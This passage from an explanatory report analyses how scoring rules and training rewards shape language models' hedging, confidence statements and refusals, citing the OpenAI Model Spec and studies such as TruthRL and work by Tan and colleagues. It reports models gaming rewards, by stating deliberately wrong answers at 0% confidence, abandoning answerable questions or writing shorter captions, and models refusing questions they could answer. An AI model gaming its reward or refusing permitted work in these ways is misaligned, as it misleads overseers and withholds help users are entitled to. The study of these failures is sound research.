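### What a hedge saves and what it costs

In Kalai and colleagues' quiz, the only options are a flat answer or no answer, whereas an adviser can also say "probably". The calculation below illustrates how their reasoning extends to verbal hedges, but it is not a published result.

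Suppose that hedging saves a points when the answer turns out to be wrong and costs h points when it turns out to be right. If the chance of being right is p, hedging changes the average score by:

(1 − p) × a − p × h

Hedging therefore pays whenever:

p < a / (a + h)

If a hedge raises the score of a wrong answer by 0.5 and lowers the score of a right one by 0.1, the model should hedge whenever its chance of being right is below 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. If the hedge lowers the score of a right answer by only 0.01, the cut-off rises to 0.5/0.51 = 0.98. A model trained under the second rule would hedge almost everything, even if it knew its chance of being right on every question. It would hedge answers with a 97% chance of being right as well as answers with a 40% chance, so a reader would learn very little from its hedges.

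The cut-off depends only on the ratio of a to h. A developer who wants hedges below 75% needs a to be three times h, the same ratio as in the quiz. Raising a, the penalty for confident errors, raises the cut-off. With h at 0.1, doubling a from 0.5 to 1 moves it from 0.83 to 0.91. To keep the cut-off where it was, the developer has to raise h, the penalty for needless hedging, in proportion. That is easy to neglect because a right answer with a "probably" in front of it looks harmless. When the reward comes from human preferences, the developer doesn't set h directly, since it depends on how much raters dislike hedged answers.

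### OpenAI's ranking of outcomes

OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks answers from confident and right at the top to confident and wrong at the bottom. This ranking was in the first draft, which OpenAI released in May 2024 with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), and was still in the October 2025 version. It implies that a and h are both above zero but does not determine their size. The three sets of points below are all consistent with it.

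| | Nearly free hedge | Cheap hedge | Expensive hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Confident wrong answer | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Best to say "I don't know" | below 34% | below 36% | below 50% |
| Best to hedge | 34% to 98% | 36% to 83% | never |
| Best to answer flatly | above 98% | above 83% | above 50% |

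The same ranking is thus compatible with a model that hedges nearly every answer and with one that never hedges. Under the scoring that penalizes hedging more, the model goes directly from not answering to answering without a hedge as its confidence passes 50%. We can't tell what the ranking would teach a model without knowing the points for each outcome, and OpenAI's document gives only the order.

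In the text around the ranking, OpenAI says the order is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty, and that a model should use reasoning and tools to become more certain where it can. Its rule of thumb is to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and more readily when a mistake could cause serious harm. In the terms used here, the value of a should grow with the stakes, so that a model hedges a drug dose at a confidence level where it would state a film's release date without hedging.

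OpenAI's worked examples mostly follow the order. When a user asks for the MD5 hash of a word, a fixed-length code that a model can rarely produce from memory, the right code after "if I remember correctly" is a minor issue, a wrong code after "I believe" is a violation, and a wrong code with no qualification is a worse one. The exception is a hard competition math problem, where refusing to try ranks below a hedged error. A flawed solution that flags a doubtful assumption is only a minor issue, while "This question is too hard for me" is a violation. The penalty for not answering therefore seems to depend on how much effort came before it.

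A larger gap is how to score answers that commit to nothing. Suppose a grader uses the points that deduct only 0.1 for hedging a right answer, and counts "it depends, and there could be advantages either way" as a hedged right answer because nothing in it is false. That reply would score 0.9 every time. A hedged guess can never average more than 0.9, and a flat answer averages 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.9 only when p is above 95%, so the empty reply would score highest on nearly every question. If the grader instead counts it as "no answer", it scores zero, and a hedged guess does better once the model is more than 36% sure. So whether a penalty for overconfidence encourages empty hedging can depend as much on how the grader classifies vague replies as on the points.

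OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update that removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On 29 October 2026, the company reorganized the text around five values, as described in its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty and transparency among them, including truthfulness about a model's uncertainty, and reports that OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The commitment to honesty about uncertainty is therefore current, but the exact ranking is best attributed to the versions from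 2024 to 2025.

### Confidence as a number

If a model has only one kind of hedge and the reward for using it is fixed, the most it can learn is how confident it must be to leave the hedge out. It can learn to use a range of phrases from "perhaps" to "almost certainly" only if the reward changes with the strength of the claim. Theorists usually study such rewards using numerical probabilities, although OpenAI's 2025 text asks models to avoid percentages unless someone requests them.

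Tan and colleagues consider a model that gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. It receives a reward f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong, and the developer chooses the two curves. They call a reward "non-hackable" if it meets three conditions:

- A right answer earns more the more confidently the model states it, and a wrong answer earns less.
- If the chance of being right is p, the average reward, p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c), is highest when the model states c = p. This makes the reward a proper scoring rule.
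- A model that states its confidence honestly earns more, on average, the likelier it is to be right. Tan and colleagues call this "best effort".

A reasonable-looking penalty can fail the second condition. Suppose a developer subtracts the absolute gap between stated confidence and the result from a model's score, so that a right answer at 70% loses 0.3 points and a wrong one loses 0.7. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.42 points on average if it says "70%", but only 0.3 if it says "100%". This penalty for miscalibration would teach the model to overstate its confidence. Squaring the gap, as the Brier score does, removes that incentive.

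The Brier score on its own fails the third condition. As a reward, it gives −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, so an honest model earns −p(1 − p) on average. At p = 0.5 that is −0.25, the lowest average an honest model can get. The same model could earn zero, the highest possible reward, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking". They count abstention as a form of it when the grader marks "I don't know" as wrong.

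Adding a point for each right answer fixes the problem, provided that the Brier term is not too heavy. If k is the weight on that term, the rewards are:

f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) = −kc²

An honest model that states c = p then earns c − kc(1 − c) on average. With k = 1 this simplifies to c², which rises as the model becomes more likely to be right. With k = 2 it becomes c(2c − 1), which is negative when c is below 0.5.

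| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness plus Brier (k = 1) | Correctness plus doubled Brier (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Under the doubled version, a model with a 40% chance of being right loses 0.08 on average if it gives its best guess with an honest "40%", and nothing if it gives up and states 0%. A developer who doubled the penalty in the hope of better calibration would be rewarding the model for giving up on every answer it thought less than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty weight of k, giving up scores better whenever the model's confidence is below 1 − 1/k. A weight of 4 therefore raises the threshold to 75%, the same as a 3-point penalty in the quiz.

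In the quiz, though, the developer chose to let the model abstain, whereas here the developer has asked for its best guess with an honest confidence, and a hedged 40% guess may be useful. Giving up on answers also makes the model look better calibrated, because a model that says "0%" and is always wrong has a calibration error of zero. A falling ECE could therefore mean that the model is discarding answers it might have got right. Tan and colleagues found models doing this selectively in training. Band and colleagues' reward avoids this problem because it rewards the probability that a reader gives to the correct answer, which stays near zero when the model deliberately discards its answer.

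Tan and colleagues also prove a link between these curves and the quiz. Suppose a model sits the quiz at every possible threshold at once, and the developer decides how much weight w(t) the quiz at each threshold carries. Stating a confidence of 0.6 amounts to answering in every quiz with a threshold below 0.6 and declining in the rest. Adding up the scores gives:

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

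Every such reward meets the three conditions, at least in a weak form that allows ties. The only other smooth rewards that do are those that add fixed amounts to f and g. With these amounts added, a right answer given with almost no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The doubled Brier reward breaks this requirement, because a right answer at 0% earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

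### Why some rewards favour underclaiming

Under every reward that meets the conditions, a model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right, p. The rewards differ in how much a model loses by stating some other confidence, c. Tan and colleagues call this loss the miscalibration penalty, the average reward for stating p minus the average reward for stating c. For correctness plus Brier with k = 1, the penalty equals (c − p)², so overstating confidence by 20 points lowers the average reward as much as understating it by 20 points.

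Other rewards are asymmetric. One, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log Hybrid, gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A second family, Overconfidence-k, penalizes overclaiming less than underclaiming. The table shows the average loss under each for a model whose true chance of being right is 70%.

| Reward | Loss from saying 90% | Loss from saying 50% |
|---|---|---|
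| Correctness plus Brier (k = 1) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log Hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |

The difference comes from the weights on the quizzes. The Brier version gives lenient thresholds more weight than strict ones, while the hybrid weights them all equally. Strict thresholds carry large penalties for errors (9 points at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99), so the hybrid penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong answer at 99% confidence scores −3.6 under the hybrid and −0.98 under the Brier version.

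A model that could state its exact chance of being right would have no reason to understate it under any of these rewards. But Tan and colleagues point out that a model may lack the capacity to be perfectly calibrated, or training may fail to get it there, in which case the shape of the penalty matters. Suppose a model's stated confidence is always 20 points above or below the figure it aims for, with equal chance, and its true chance of being right is 70%. Under the Brier version it should still aim for 70%. Under the hybrid its best aim is 60%, because the hybrid penalizes overclaiming so heavily, so training would reward the model for sounding about ten points less sure than it should.

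Something similar can happen when a model must choose from a short list of phrases. Tan and colleagues prove that if a model may state only certain confidence values, a non-hackable reward favours one of the two values on either side of the truth, under mild assumptions. Suppose the model can say only "probably" (0.6) or "very likely" (0.9), and has a 77% chance of being right. The Brier version favours "very likely", which is slightly nearer, but the hybrid favours "probably". A model trained on the hybrid would use the weaker phrase for a wider range of answers, and would sound more cautious even though it was no worse at identifying wrong answers.

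This kind of caution is milder than blanket hedging because the model still sounds surer of its better answers. Its AUROC could therefore stay the same while its ECE worsened. Tan and colleagues suggest that a lopsided reward may be useful when a developer has to trade accuracy against calibration.

### How much a model can know about its own errors

All these calculations assume that the model has some estimate of p. Yona and colleagues doubt that this estimate is good enough to remove most errors. Their 2026 paper collects published AUROC figures for models' confidence on realistic factual questions, and most fall between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Both models are several generations behind those on sale in late 2026, so the range may have shifted.

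The simulated model that gave up 52% of its right answers to reach a 5% error rate had an AUROC of 0.71, near the bottom of that range. At the top, 0.85, the loss is still about 28%. The loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which reportedly no method has reached on questions that depend on knowledge. A heavy penalty on wrong answers can push a model to give up more right answers in exchange for fewer errors, but it cannot by itself reduce how many the model must give up to reach a given error rate.

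Yona and colleagues conjecture that it is inherently hard to train a model to recognise its errors better. They argue that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, with less progress in recognising which facts they lack. They also cite work in which researchers trained models to confess to deliberate safety violations, but the habit did not carry over to factual errors. Their explanation is that a model cannot report a mistake without some internal sign of it. They cite proofs that no computable model can verify every truth, but these don't establish how many of its errors a model could detect. Against their conjecture, they mention findings that reasoning models express their confidence better, and that signals from inside a model have worked as training rewards. The conjecture therefore rests mostly on attempts that have failed so far.

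A model that can't tell its errors from its truths can't choose the right answers to withhold. Yona and colleagues argue that hedging, which they propose, avoids this problem because a faithful hedge has to match only the model's own uncertainty. They also argue that a model with a search engine still needs to detect gaps in its knowledge, because it has to decide when to search and how far to trust the results over its stored knowledge.

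Their target can conflict with the rewards described above. Suppose a model gives the same reply on every attempt to each of 100 questions, and ten of the replies are popular misconceptions. A faithful model would state all 100 without hedging. A reward that checks answers against the truth would penalize it heavily for the ten, and since nothing distinguishes them from the other 90, it would score best by saying "90% sure" every time. This is blanket hedging within that group of answers, but it is also perfectly calibrated. Yona and colleagues would leave the ten errors unhedged as "honest mistakes" and rely on better knowledge to remove them.

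Imperfect self-knowledge also changes what an honest pattern of hedging looks like. With the simulation's figures, a model that answers 1,000 questions gets 750 right and 250 wrong. Suppose it hedges its less confident answers instead of withholding them. It gives about 380 answers without a hedge, of which some 20 are wrong. It hedges the other 620, and most of those, roughly 390, are right. The model is still using its knowledge well, since its unhedged answers are right about 95% of the time and its hedged ones about 63%.

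When a hedge gains 0.5 points on a wrong answer and loses 0.1 on a right one, hedging the 620 doubtful answers gains 115 points and loses 39. Hedging the 380 confident answers as well would gain only 10 points and lose 36, so the model does best by stating those without a hedge. If the loss on a right answer falls to 0.01, hedging the 360 right answers among the confident ones loses less than 4 points. The model would then score higher by hedging all 1,000, even though its knowledge of its own errors hasn't changed.

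## Training experiments: what models learned under calibration rewards

Training runs are needed to find out which habit a model learns, because a scoring rule's formula shows only which habit would earn the most points. Researchers have tried most of the rules above on open-weight models of roughly 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, nearly always with questions that have an answer key. Because a model can reduce its calibration error just by sounding less confident, the more informative result in each run is whether it expresses more doubt about its wrong answers than its right ones, preferably on kinds of questions it was not trained on.

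### Confidence as a number

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with the rule that adds a Brier term to a point for a right answer. For each question, the model reasoned, answered, wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two supplied paragraphs. The researchers deleted one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information needed to answer. They trained a second copy for correctness alone, then tested both on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

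| Test and model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 40% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, correctness plus Brier | 62% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Six unseen collections, before training | 53% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Six unseen collections, correctness only | 54% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six unseen collections, correctness plus Brier | 56% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

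The copy trained for correctness has a Brier score and an ECE equal to its error rate, as happens when a model claims 100% confidence every time. The Brier term changed that with almost no loss of accuracy. The AUROC of 0.68 on unseen collections matters most because a model that had only learned to sound humbler would have stayed at 0.5. The signal is still weak, just below the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that covers most of the figures Yona and colleagues collected.

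On HotpotQA, most of the fall in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21 could come from a change in tone alone, with the model stating its average accuracy for every answer. A model that was right 62% of the time and always said "62%" would score 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24. The rest of the improvement came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

On the unseen datasets, the model's remaining calibration errors tended towards overconfidence. Damani and colleagues asked the model the same question many times and added up the average confidence it gave to each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA and exceeded 1 on the other datasets, though by less than it did for the copy trained on correctness.

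Asking for more reflection did not have the same effect. Prompting the correctness-only copy to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the calibration-trained model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis. Even without calibration training, the model seems to have had much of the information it needed. The average probability that the correctness-only copy assigned to the words of its answers gave an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than the calibration-trained model's confidence. On other datasets that AUROC dropped to 0.60, so the training did add something that carried over.

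How well this training transfers to other subjects depends on the training questions. A version trained on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on other subjects. A warm-up on 500 written analyses of uncertainty raised these to 0.78 and 0.66, but accuracy on the other subjects fell from 51% to 44%.

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) rewarded stated confidence on factual questions with a logarithmic score, which penalizes both overconfidence and underconfidence. They report much better calibration, which held on new tasks without further training, but this doesn't show whether stated confidence was lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding calibration alone also encourages models, especially larger ones, to give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence, as described earlier.

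### Rewards that emptied the answers

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model under a range of rewards on four datasets, two of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. When a logarithmic or Brier score was the only reward, accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four. On easy problems from BigMath, one of the mathematics datasets, it fell from 95% to less than 0.1%. Models that learned to exploit a reward this way gave replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

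The mixed rewards gave a more varied picture. The table shows accuracy under three of them.

| Questions | Correctness only | Plus Brier | Plus doubled Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, easy | 63% | 63% | 53% |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, medium | 43% | 42% | 23% |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, hard | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53% | 51% | 0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 42% | 40% | 0% |
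| BigMath, hard | 32% | 31% | 32% |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with the doubled Brier term lost about a sixth of its right answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. This suggests that the model could tell hard questions from easy ones to some degree, and that the reward led it to use that ability to choose which questions to abandon. The result matches the calculation that giving up scores better on average when the chance of being right is below 50%. On DeepMath, a harder mathematics collection, the model abandoned everything, including problems it had been solving half the time. On BigMath it abandoned nothing, although it solved only 32% of the hard problems, far below the 50% cut-off. The calculation shows when giving up would score better, but Tan and colleagues leave open when training will lead a model to do so.

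They also compared eight rewards without this incentive, ordered from those most lenient on overclaiming to those most lenient on underclaiming. In most runs, models trained with rewards nearer the underclaiming end were less overconfident than the others, though on BigMath both the ordinary Brier reward and the Brier-log Hybrid, which penalizes overclaiming the most, produced well-calibrated models. On easy DeepMath problems, accuracy was 33% with the hybrid, compared with 53% when the reward depended on correctness alone. In theory, the hybrid gives a model no reason to answer worse, so the drop probably reflects difficulty in training. These comparisons measure a model's level of confidence on the collection it trained on, and provide little evidence of how well it distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

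### Learning to say "I don't know"

A simpler design lets the model decline to answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) scored answers as in Kalai and colleagues' quiz, deducting λ points for a wrong answer, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each value of λ from 0 to 20. The models solved logic puzzles about an island where some inhabitants always lie and the rest always tell the truth. The prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it lacked confidence.

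With no penalty, the model answered nearly everything and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of λ = 1, it declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and 95% of its answers were right, up from 84%. With λ = 10, it declined about 40% of all puzzles and was right more than 99% of the time when it answered. The model learned to tell which puzzles it was likely to get wrong, though it was trained and tested on only one kind of puzzle.

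Some refusals were unnecessary. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the λ = 1 model again each time it declined, up to 64 attempts in all, its refusals dropped from 19.5% to 0.5% and its right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. So about four in five of the extra answers were right, well above the 50% accuracy beyond which answering earns more expected reward than declining. Part of the gain may come from fresh reasoning on later attempts, so a model that got stuck on one attempt may still have been right to decline then.

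With λ = 20, the model refused every puzzle and scored zero. This was a failure of training rather than a sensible response to the penalty, because the λ = 10 model would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle under the λ = 20 scoring.

The same design works on factual questions. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) set the penalty at 1 point and trained two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, on a question-answering collection called CRAG. They also tested the models on three other collections. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, the Meta model, with access to retrieved documents.

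| Test | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | "I don't know", after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (training collection) | 49%, 57% | 44%, 19% | 24% |
| Natural Questions | 45%, 54% | 51%, 25% | 21% |
| HotpotQA | 45%, 52% | 49%, 15% | 33% |
| MuSiQue | 13%, 15% | 73%, 16% | 69% |

The model declined to answer most often on MuSiQue, the hardest collection for it. Averaged over the four collections, it gave about 8 fewer right answers and about 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than a copy rewarded only for correctness. If it had withheld the same number of answers at random, it would have lost about 19 right ones.

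Wei and colleagues also varied the points for "I don't know". The next table gives the cut-offs, which follow from the points, and the results for CRAG.

| Points for "I don't know" | Best to decline when chance of being right is below | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

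The model declined 8.6 more questions per 100 in the second row than in the first, and nearly all of them had been wrong answers. It declined another 9.7 in the third row, of which 6.1 (63%) had been right. That share is between 50% and 75%, the range in which the new rule should make a model decline instead of answer. These are separate training runs, so a point or two may be noise, but the pattern suggests that the model followed its incentives fairly closely. The extra refusals in the last row came from a larger reward for refusing, not from the model being worse at judging what it knew.

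In the same experiments, one model clearly learned mainly to sound cautious. To train it with R-Tuning, the researchers first asked the untrained model each training question 256 times. If no attempt was right, they made "I don't know" the correct answer, and they then had the model imitate these examples. R-Tuning worked moderately well on CRAG. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning model declined 91% of the questions and got 2% right, while the untrained model got 83% right. The model trained with the three-way reward got 85% right and declined 3%. Both models were trained on factual questions, but only the R-Tuning model extended its refusals to arithmetic it could do.

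### A penalty that silences known answers

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) may explain the refusals at λ = 20. Che, Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on factual questions. Each model had to choose at the first word whether to answer or refuse. They mixed questions the model usually got right with many it usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose points.

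At first the losses reduce the model's tendency to answer all questions, including easy ones, because the same mechanism governs that tendency throughout. Once the model seldom answers, training rarely produces an answer to an easy question that can be rewarded. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull fades along with the reward signal. Both are proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of answering. This product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.00002 when P is 0.00002.

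On 500 new questions from the easy group, the smaller model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced it to reply, it was right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers. In a control run that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. All three repetitions gave the same result. In a single run, the larger model also nearly stopped answering within ten steps, stayed that way for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on many of the easy questions.

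A developer might miss the problem because the reward curve rises as the model learns to refuse everything. Refusing everything scores zero, which is better than a negative score.

*TruthRL* shows no such collapse. Che and colleagues respond that its penalty was only 1 point and that its data may have been easy enough for a model to gain points by answering everything. They did not test refusals in free text, where a model may reason at length before it declines. Their result shows that an error penalty can make a model decline questions it can answer. But they built the training mix to meet the conditions for collapse, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary training meets them.

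Their remedy is to make the model answer every question and report a confidence, to reward correctness together with a Brier score, and to withhold doubtful answers only after training. In the smaller model, this raised the share of questions it would answer from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. If the accuracy and the Brier score cover the same questions, reporting 69% confidence on every question would have scored 0.21, so the model's reports did little to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The confidence also came from a small added component that read the model's internal state, not from the model's own words.

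### Confidence targets in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the prompt, which requires a single model that can adjust its caution to match. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, explain why an earlier attempt produced a model that did not respond to the target. Standard training compares several answers to the same question, subtracts their average score and divides by their spread. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which four are wrong and four are refusals. After the division, each refusal counts as +1 and each error as −1, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9, so the training signal no longer reflects the target.

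He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties so that a few very strict targets would not dominate. They trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions with targets from 0 to 90%, and tested them on eight collections. As the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's refusals rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, about nine points short of the strictest target. When told to answer everything, it was about as accurate as a model trained for correctness alone.

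On a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, wrong answers disappeared much faster than right ones as the target accuracy rose, so refusals mainly replaced answers that were likely to be wrong. The results were worse on SimpleQA Verified, a set of questions about obscure facts. The 30-billion-parameter model could answer about 8% of them correctly, and its accuracy fell short of the target by 37 points on average, although the average target was only 45%. On the researchers' combined score, it did worse than a model that refused every question. A model of the same size, trained with Damani and colleagues' method for comparison, scored lower still and no better than one trained for correctness alone.

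The Llama model in *TruthRL*, by contrast, learned to decline 84.5% of a set of factual questions that almost no method could answer. That model had trained on factual questions, whereas the confidence-target models trained on mathematics and supplied texts. The evidence therefore suggests that a model's ability to recognize its own errors carries over between some subjects but not others, and that recall of rare facts is the hardest case. When models failed on unfamiliar material in these runs, they were usually overconfident.

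### Doubt in words

Most of these models produced a number or a refusal and never used a hedge. A program can easily score numbers and refusals, but training a model to write "probably" in the right places is harder.

One approach makes the reward depend on a reader's response, as Band and colleagues did with their simulated forecasts. Damani and colleagues describe LACIE, a 2024 method by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, in which one model speaks, another listens, and the speaker's reward depends on how confident it sounds to the listener. According to Tan and colleagues, models trained this way tended to abstain when unsure.

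Another approach is to train models to imitate hedged examples. Eikema and colleagues do this with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which adds the hedges using sentence templates. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* and found that the tuned models repeated the same hedging phrases and sentence patterns, especially in long answers. The gains from tuning were largely confined to tasks like those in training, and one of the two main models fell in accuracy from 55% to 38%.

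Their own method has two stages. In the first, the model attaches a number to each sentence it writes. The reward depends mostly on how closely these numbers match its intrinsic confidence, with smaller parts for correctness, agreement with the facts and format. The model also predicts what share of its numbers will turn out to be faithful. The accuracy of that prediction is:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

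When an answer is more faithful than the model's other attempts, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by 1 + Z, where Z measures how accurate the model's prediction was. A perfect prediction has a Z of 1, which doubles that part of the signal. A model that predicts 90% and achieves 50% has a Z of 0.84. In the second stage, a different model looks up hedges that suit each number and rewrites the answer with them.

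Liu and colleagues keep wording out of the reward because rewarding it might teach the model a single stock phrase. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few high-scoring outputs, and the usual measures of faithfulness don't penalize a model for repeating the same phrases. Separating the stages also lets a developer change the style for a new audience without retraining the model.

The experiment used 2,000 questions about obscure facts for training and ten collections of questions for testing, with a refined version of the cMFG score, in which 1 is perfect.

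| Model and method | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-stage method, in words | 0.82 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.67 | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B, two-stage method, in words | 0.83 | 57% |

The trained models' numbers also tracked intrinsic confidence across its full range, so the models had not learned to be equally cautious about everything. Human judges preferred the new hedges to those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in about 96% of comparisons of variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit.

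Liu and colleagues also report a Brier score, which compares intrinsic confidence with whether the answers were correct (lower is better). The Llama model scored 0.26 after training, while always stating 41% confidence would have scored no more than 0.24. Training without the self-prediction step gave a better score of 0.20, despite lower faithfulness. So the Llama model's hedges reflected its intrinsic confidence well, but that confidence was a poor guide to its errors. The Qwen model did better, with 0.19.

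### Vague phrases as a way out of a penalty

In the runs above, a model could avoid a penalty by lowering its stated confidence or refusing to answer. In a long description, it could also hedge each detail. The closest case is *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to describe pictures in detail. A judge model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared each caption with a reference caption, checked every difference against the picture, and marked errors by type and severity.

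The researchers expected captions to escape these marks through phrases such as "possibly", "might be" or "A or B". They told the judge to count a hedge as an error when the picture clearly settles the matter, and they also reduced the final reward R for surplus vague phrases:

R × exp(−c × max(0, n − f))

Here n is the number of vague phrases in the caption, f is an allowance that grows with the caption's length, and c sets the strength of the discount. If c were 0.1, a caption with five phrases over its allowance would keep 61% of its reward. The discount penalizes needless hedging but leaves room for a few hedges that reflect real uncertainty.

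The main results don't compare the number of vague phrases with and without the discount, so they can't confirm that the model would otherwise have hedged to avoid penalties. The researchers did consider this risk serious enough to guard against it twice.

The captioning experiments do show a related way for models to avoid penalties, which is to say less. When the judge gave each caption a single overall score, false details fell quickly, but captions became much shorter and left out more of the picture. On a separate test of descriptive detail, the average score fell from 69.5 to between 65.8 and 67.9. When the judge itemised errors and the reward was relative to the reference, the average rose to 71.5. In runs without the discount for vague phrases, raising the weight on serious errors in two steps cut false details per caption from 2.18 to 1.60 and then 1.32, while missing facts rose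 from 0.49 to 0.76 and then 0.92.

### From answer keys to advice

In all of these experiments a grader could check a claim against an answer key or a picture, which it couldn't do for the borrower's question about the loan. Tan and colleagues point out that they treat each answer as wholly right or wholly wrong. They also leave open whether a model that lacks necessary information should say so with full confidence or guess with almost none. The HotpotQA questions with deleted paragraphs resemble the question from the borrower who forgot to mention the interest rate. The reward there taught the model to guess and state a low confidence number, but asking for the rate would help the borrower more.

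Conditional advice has no obvious place in these rules either. "If your rate is above 6%, repay first" is neither a flat answer nor a refusal, and a grader with three categories might put it in any of them. A developer could replace the answer key with a judge model, but Che and colleagues warn that their argument for honest confidence weakens in proportion to how often the judge gives credit to hedged text. Such a judge might also reward an empty "it depends".

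Caution learned on one kind of question can also transfer badly to others, as R-Tuning's refusals on school mathematics show, or not transfer at all, as the confidence-target models show on obscure facts. None of these studies trained two copies of a model on checkable questions, one with a penalty for confident errors and one without, and then asked both for advice about money, health or relationships. That comparison would show whether the penalty makes a model hedge more when giving advice, and whether it hedges the parts that are doubtful.

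## What human raters, AI judges and training texts reward in practice

In the training experiments, researchers deliberately added a penalty for overconfidence. A chatbot's tone in ordinary advice depends on other signals: the choices of human raters, the reward models trained on those choices, the AI judges that stand in for raters, and its training texts. Ordinary training would push models towards hedging if these signals punished confident errors, but most of the evidence suggests that they tend to punish hedging instead.

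### From base model to chatbot

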